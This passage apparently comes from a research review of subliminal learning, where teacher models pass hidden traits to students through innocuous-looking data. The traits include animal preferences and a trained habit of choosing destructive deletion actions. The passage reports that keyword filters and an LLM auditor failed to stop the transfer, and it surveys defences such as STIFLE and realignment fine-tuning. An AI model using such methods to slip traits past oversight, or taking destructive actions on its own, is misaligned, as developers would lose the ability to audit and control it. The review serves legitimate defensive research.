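| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random-task student's results show that part of the increase in the first column does not come from a deletion habit. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and their students learned to do the same. When the students could investigate first, the two control students chose destructive actions about as rarely as the original model, but the deletion teacher's student still chose them far more often.

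Dang and colleagues then added a language-model auditor after the keyword filter and told it to flag anything that even hinted at destruction. It removed 1 of 1,200 trajectories, a plan in which the filter had missed a call to purge records. Transfer did not fall, as the average rate of destructive first actions was 41.8%, compared with 35.5% before the audit.

The three students behind the 35.5% average had rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Results vary so much between training runs that the higher rate doesn't mean the audit made matters worse. After retraining without the one plan, the lowest rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, probably also mostly by chance. The result does show that the student didn't need any plan that the auditor could recognise as destructive.

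Some of the signal may have come from the filter, which discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', leaving an unusual selection of prompts. No audit of individual plans could detect that. But transfer also occurred in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues could not find what transmitted the habit. They didn't compute influence scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether attribution would have identified the responsible plans.

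### When the transfer fails

Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. With an adapter, the effect was strongest when the rank, which measures the adapter's capacity, was intermediate. The best rank was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank they tried. They saw no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, although Dang and colleagues later transferred the deletion habit in the same model family.

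The student also needs a familiar context to show the preference. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt. When the prompt called it Qwen, the rate was only 0.9%, below the original 8.9%. For students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, so the preference was tied to part of the prompt.

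Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect is usually absent with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters and explicit penalties on changing the model could both produce it, and more data strengthened it. The researchers suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions. If a model can change only a little, adopting the teacher's preference may be an easier way to imitate the teacher's numbers than learning the number patterns separately.

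A stronger signal can overcome some of these limits. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt steered the teacher with a vector trained to produce the bias, instead of using an instruction. This transferred biases much more reliably and didn't require a low-rank adapter, so a developer can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent transfer.

These conditions matter for attribution because a text's influence on a trait doesn't depend on the text alone. The same list of numbers can strengthen a preference for wolves with one adapter and do nothing with another. Even when transfer works, it is hard to trace to individual examples. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, so each presumably contributes very little.

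Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found the signal in the tokens where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's, and that masking those tokens during training eliminates the effect. A scoring method that compares the two models could therefore find data that a reader can't recognise.

### How much separation is enough

A developer may not need to leave other concepts exactly unchanged. In the invented example, if B and C are allowed to fall by 0.5 each, removing half of the first example and half of the third lowers A by 2.5. That is more than the 2.17 possible when B and C must stay the same, and no example needs extra weight.

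Some real datasets seem to allow this kind of partial separation. In grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues, removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon barely affected most others. Kowal and colleagues avoided much of the harm from a chat dataset without losing its benefit for instruction following. But rewriting examples to strengthen refusal clearly changed how a model handled harmless requests, so the separation can fail between closely related behaviours.

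Even the deletion habit was limited in scope. Dang and colleagues found that the students almost always obeyed instructions that forbade destruction, with one exception at 14.1%. The main student's scores on knowledge and maths tests stayed close to the original model's. The training mostly changed what the student did when its instructions left the choice open.

Separation may also be easier in a model's weights than in its training data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, removed subliminal traits without knowing in advance what they were. They had one teacher generate datasets for ten different tasks, such as listing colours, solving maths problems and summarising news, and fine-tuned a separate adapter on each. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that the trait changes the weights in much the same way every time, while useful skills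 vary from task to task. If Δ̄ is the average weight update and S is the covariance of the updates across tasks, the estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\,\bar\Delta$$

Suppose the updates average 1 along the trait direction, with a variance of 0.01, and 5 along a skill direction, with a variance of 4. The skill dominates the average update. But if the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill.

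For each task they tested, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from the other nine adapters and subtracted it from that task's adapter. In the cases they show, subtracting the right amount removed the animal preference while preserving performance on the task. Subtracting too much brought the preference back and harmed performance.

This is good evidence that a trait can be separated from a skill even when no filter could separate them in the text. However, the experiments cover only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model. The method's assumptions would fail for a trait that the task requires. The researchers measured performance on the task, so they could have missed changes in other traits.

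Fine-tuning on correct data can also remove a broad effect while leaving more of the narrow one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code, using a small amount of correct data. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the general misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But after further training, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

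Such quick recoveries may be partly an artifact of reply length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but that most of this effect came from differences in the length of the replies. When the replies were made similar in length, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

Another option is to prevent the broad effect during training. Paulo and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who taught a model narrow bad behaviour without general misalignment by penalising it for drifting from the original model's predictions. However, Kaczér and colleagues compared several training-time methods and found none that fully preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing general misalignment.
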